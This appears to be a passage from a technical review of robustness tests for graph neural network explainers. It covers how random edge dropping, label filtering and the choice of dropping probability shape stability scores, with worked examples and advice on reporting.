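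When dropping edges flips a graph's predicted label, the similarity between its old and new counterfactual explanations should fall sharply. The new explanation has to push the prediction back the other way, so there is little reason for it to contain the same edges. Suppose explanations score 0.7 on graphs that keep their label and 0.3 on the rest. If 65 per cent of graphs keep their label, the average is 0.56, even though the score is still 0.7 on the graphs where a comparison makes sense.

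It is also unclear how much noise "5 per cent" means. An average NCI1 molecule has 30 atoms and 32 bonds. If the probability applies to existing bonds, 5 per cent changes one or two of them. If it applies to all 435 pairs of atoms, it changes about 22 pairs, and about 20 of those changes are new bonds, which would make most molecules unrecognisable to a chemist. The paper's phrase, "randomly adding or removing edges", fits either reading.

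D4Explainer also has an advantage in this test. It is a diffusion model, which learns to recover graphs from deliberately corrupted copies, and its training flips each possible edge with a probability of up to 0.5. The noise in the robustness test is a mild version of the noise it has already learned to undo. Because it can add edges, it could in principle even restore a lost edge, which an ordinary explainer could not score. This is a strength if users face that kind of noise, but the result may not hold when the missing edges follow a different pattern.

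The main stability test in *GNNX-BENCH* adds noise by inserting a set number of edges between pairs of nodes that had none. RCExplainer and PGExplainer were consistently more stable than the others, and methods that train across many graphs did better than those that fit each graph separately, such as GNNExplainer. But this test cannot measure how explanations respond to edge loss, because all the original edges remain available and the highest possible score is 1 at any noise level. Stability fell further under adversarial flips, which can delete edges as well as add them. *GNNX-BENCH* attributes this to the wider choice of edges that such flips can target.

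Adding a fixed number of edges also changes smaller graphs proportionally more. Five extra edges would increase the number of edges in an average AIDS molecule by 31 per cent, and in an average IMDB-B graph by 5 per cent. The relative size of the change therefore cannot explain why stability was lower on IMDB-B.

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* uses the mildest of these tests. It adds or removes 4 per cent of a graph's edges and slightly perturbs the features of 4 per cent of its nodes, provided the prediction stays the same. The average graph in its datasets has between 19 and 27 edges, so the noise usually affects a single edge or node. Dropping each edge independently at $p = 0.04$ would be milder still, since it would leave a 25-edge graph unchanged in 36 per cent of draws.

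On BBBP the study only removed edges, which makes it the closest of the published results to a pure dropping test. These are the Jaccard indices between the changes that each explainer proposed before and after the noise:

| Explainer | Index on BBBP |
|---|---|
| GCFExplainer | 0.90 |
| DR-CFGNN | 0.79 |
| GIST | 0.70 |
| CF² | 0.34 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.04 |

GCFExplainer's stability is unsurprising because it looks for general rules that apply to large parts of a dataset. DR-CFGNN, the study's own method, first deletes edges that support the current prediction, then adds edges that would complete a pattern from another class. RSGG-CE samples its changes from learned edge probabilities. RSGG-CE's index was below 0.07 on all seven datasets, and repeated runs without noise would show whether edge loss contributes much to these low values.

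The index tends to give generous scores for two reasons. When an explainer offers several counterfactuals, the index uses the best-matching pair, which helps methods that produce many. The average also covers only graphs for which the explainer again found a counterfactual with the same change of class after the noise, so failures on harder graphs don't lower it. The study reports the success rate separately, with confidence intervals, and the two figures need to be read together. Even with so little noise, the study found that no explainer designed for individual graphs was reliably robust across all the datasets.

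At a noise level of 10 per cent, the ceiling for top-$k$ lists depends on how much of the noise is edge loss. If all of it is loss, the ceiling is 0.82. If half is loss and half is addition, as in mixed tests like RCExplainer's, only 5 per cent of the original edges disappear and the ceiling is 0.90. With additions alone, it is 1. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between explainers.

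### Why distant evidence fades first

The ceiling assumes that a surviving edge can be as important as it was before the dropping. This is often false for edges far from the node being explained, because their messages have to cross other edges that may be missing.

Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Random Edge-Dropping on Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks*, calculated how dropping changes a GNN's sensitivity, meaning how strongly one node's final vector responds to another node's features. Their basic model is a GCN without non-linear steps, in which each node takes the mean of its own vector and its neighbours'. If $K$ of a node's $d$ neighbours remain, its own vector has weight $1/(K+1)$. Averaged over draws, the weights are

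$$w_{\text{self}} = \frac{1 - p^{d+1}}{(1-p)(d+1)}, \qquad w_{\text{neighbour}} = \frac{1 - w_{\text{self}}}{d} .$$

For a node with three neighbours, the node's own weight and each neighbour's weight are 0.25 when nothing is missing. At $p = 0.1$, the node's own weight rises to 0.278 and each neighbour's falls to 0.241. At $p = 0.5$, they are 0.469 and 0.177. The node's own weight rises because its own vector is never missing.

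These small changes multiply over many layers. In a six-layer model, a message from a node six steps away has to advance at every layer, so the reduced neighbour weight is applied six times. If every node on the path has three neighbours, sensitivity falls to $(0.241/0.25)^6$, or 80 per cent, of its original value at $p = 0.1$, and to 13 per cent at $p = 0.5$. Singh and colleagues prove that for nodes exactly as many steps away as the model has layers, sensitivity always falls as $p$ increases.

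A message from a nearer node can wait in place for some rounds, and dropping edges makes waiting more likely to preserve it, so there is no general rule for nearer nodes. In 100 graphs from the Proteins dataset, again with six layers, dropping edges raised the average sensitivity of nodes to themselves and to their direct neighbours and lowered it for more distant pairs. The result extends to GCNs with ReLU units under the assumption that each route through the network is active with the same probability.

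They analyse DropEdge, which here draws a new set of missing edges for every layer, whereas an explanation test removes the same edges from all layers. If the test drops both directions of an edge together, sensitivity in the six-step example falls to 67 per cent instead of 80. This is because a node in the middle of an intact route must have kept at least two edges, so it has more neighbours left than average and gives each a smaller weight. Under GIN's sum rule, the remaining messages gain no weight to make up for the lost ones, and sensitivity falls to $0.9^6$, or 53 per cent.

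The dropping probability affects the result even when the test scores only surviving edges. Suppose each edge is dropped with probability 0.1, and an important edge is the third of three on the only route to the node being explained. If it survives, the other two both survive with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. In the other 19 per cent of these draws, the edge still exists but can no longer influence the prediction, so a correct explainer must lower its relevance to zero.

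An explainer that always favours the nearest edges would change its explanations less often and look more robust. The comparison between explainers is most misleading for tasks that depend on distant parts of the graph, and it becomes more misleading as $p$ grows. One remedy is to report the result separately for edges at each distance from the node.

### What the label filter leaves behind

The effect of discarding draws that change the predicted label also depends on $p$. Suppose a model predicts "toxic" as long as at least four of a motif's six edges are present. Suppose also that the explainer is ideal in the earlier sense, so it lists the surviving motif edges first and fills the rest of its top six with other edges.

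| $p$ | Draws that keep the label | Motif edges lost: all draws | Motif edges lost: retained draws | Average Jaccard: all draws | Average Jaccard: retained draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3.00 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

At $p = 0.1$ the filter hardly matters. At $p = 0.5$ it raises the score from 0.36 to 0.58, although the explainer is unchanged. The retained graphs have lost half of their unimportant edges but only 27 per cent of the motif, because the filter removes graphs whose label changed when more of the motif was lost. As $p$ grows, the filter increasingly selects graphs that happened to keep most of the motif, which flattens the curve of scores.

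The filter can also change which graphs dominate the result. Suppose half of the graphs in a sample need all six edges of a motif to keep their label, while the other half keep it whichever edges are dropped. If all the retained draws are pooled, the first half supplies 35 per cent of them at $p = 0.1$, 21 per cent at $p = 0.2$ and less than 2 per cent at $p = 0.5$, so the result at high $p$ describes almost only the second half. Averaging within each graph before averaging across graphs prevents this, as long as every graph has some retained draws.

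Keeping all the draws isn't a full solution, since an explanation ought to change when the prediction does. Capping the noise, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids the worst of the problem, but the NCI1 figure shows that a cap that suits one dataset can be too high for another. A sensible report would give the average with and without the filter, along with the share of draws that kept the label. If the two averages are close, the filter has little effect on the result, but if they are far apart, the filtered average applies only to a selected group of graphs.

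### How two explainers can change places

Because explainers fail in different ways, a comparison at one value of $p$ may not hold at another. Consider two explainers on graphs with a six-edge motif:

- Explainer A is deterministic and returns the motif. Its similarity is 1 if the whole motif survives and 0.3 if any of its edges is missing, so its average is $0.3 + 0.7(1-p)^6$.
- Explainer B uses a fixed rule that ignores missing edges, but adds random noise to every score. Its similarity is 0.75 at every $p$.

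| $p$ | Explainer A | Explainer B | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.75 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.75 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.75 | B |

The ranking of A and B reverses at a dropping probability of $p \approx 0.07$, well within the range that published tests use. Someone who tested only at 0.05 would recommend A, while someone who tested only at 0.1 would recommend B, even though both had measured correctly.

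The whole curve is much more informative than either point. B's score is below 1 even when almost no edges are dropped, which suggests a noise floor, and it does not change as more edges are dropped. A's score starts near 1 and falls at about the rate at which random draws damage the motif, so a faithfulness test on the reduced graphs should come next.

### Choosing and reporting $p$

The best guide to $p$ is the fraction of the data likely to be missing. If one survey of a protein network found 900 interactions, and a second, independent survey detected 720 of them, the second survey missed 20 per cent. Setting $p = 0.2$ then imitates the difference between one survey and the next. This value will be too low if both surveys tend to miss the same interactions, because comparing them can't reveal interactions missing from both.

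Chemists normally know all the bonds in a molecule, so there is no rate of missing edges for the dropping probability to match. The question is usually whether the explanation survives a minimal change, so removing exactly one or two edges is clearer than choosing a probability. It also avoids draws that remove nothing.

Whatever the main value of $p$, it helps to test several, such as 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and plot the results as a curve. An efficient way is to give each edge one random number between 0 and 1 and drop the edge at every $p$ above that number. The graph at $p = 0.1$ then lacks all the edges missing at 0.05, plus a few more, so differences along the curve come from the extra dropped edges and not from new random draws. Using the same random numbers for every explainer also makes comparisons between explainers more precise.

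Low values of $p$ require more draws. At $p = 0.01$, only 6 per cent of draws drop any edge of a six-edge motif, and with 20 draws there is a 30 per cent chance that none of them does. The result would then not show how the explainer responds to damage to the motif, where damage matters most. Each graph may therefore need more draws than the overall confidence interval alone requires.

The label-retention rate should have its own confidence interval. The counterfactual study uses the Wilson interval for its success rates, which works well for small samples and also applies here. If 65 of 100 graphs keep their label after one draw each, the 95 per cent interval runs from 55 to 74 per cent. With several draws per graph, the interval has to allow for the similarity between draws from the same graph.

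A report should give the number of edges lost as well as $p$, because readers cannot convert one to the other without knowing the size of the graphs. It should also state whether the test added edges and whether the score counts dropped edges as losses. For a test on 50 molecules with 30 bonds each, an adequate summary might read: "We dropped each bond with probability 0.1, removing both directions together, and lost 3.0 bonds on average. We made 20 draws per molecule, and 88 per cent of the 1,000 draws kept the label. Counting dropped bonds as losses, the top-ten Jaccard index was 0.60 over all draws and 0.63 over those that kept the label. The chance level was 0.20 and the ceiling was 0.83."
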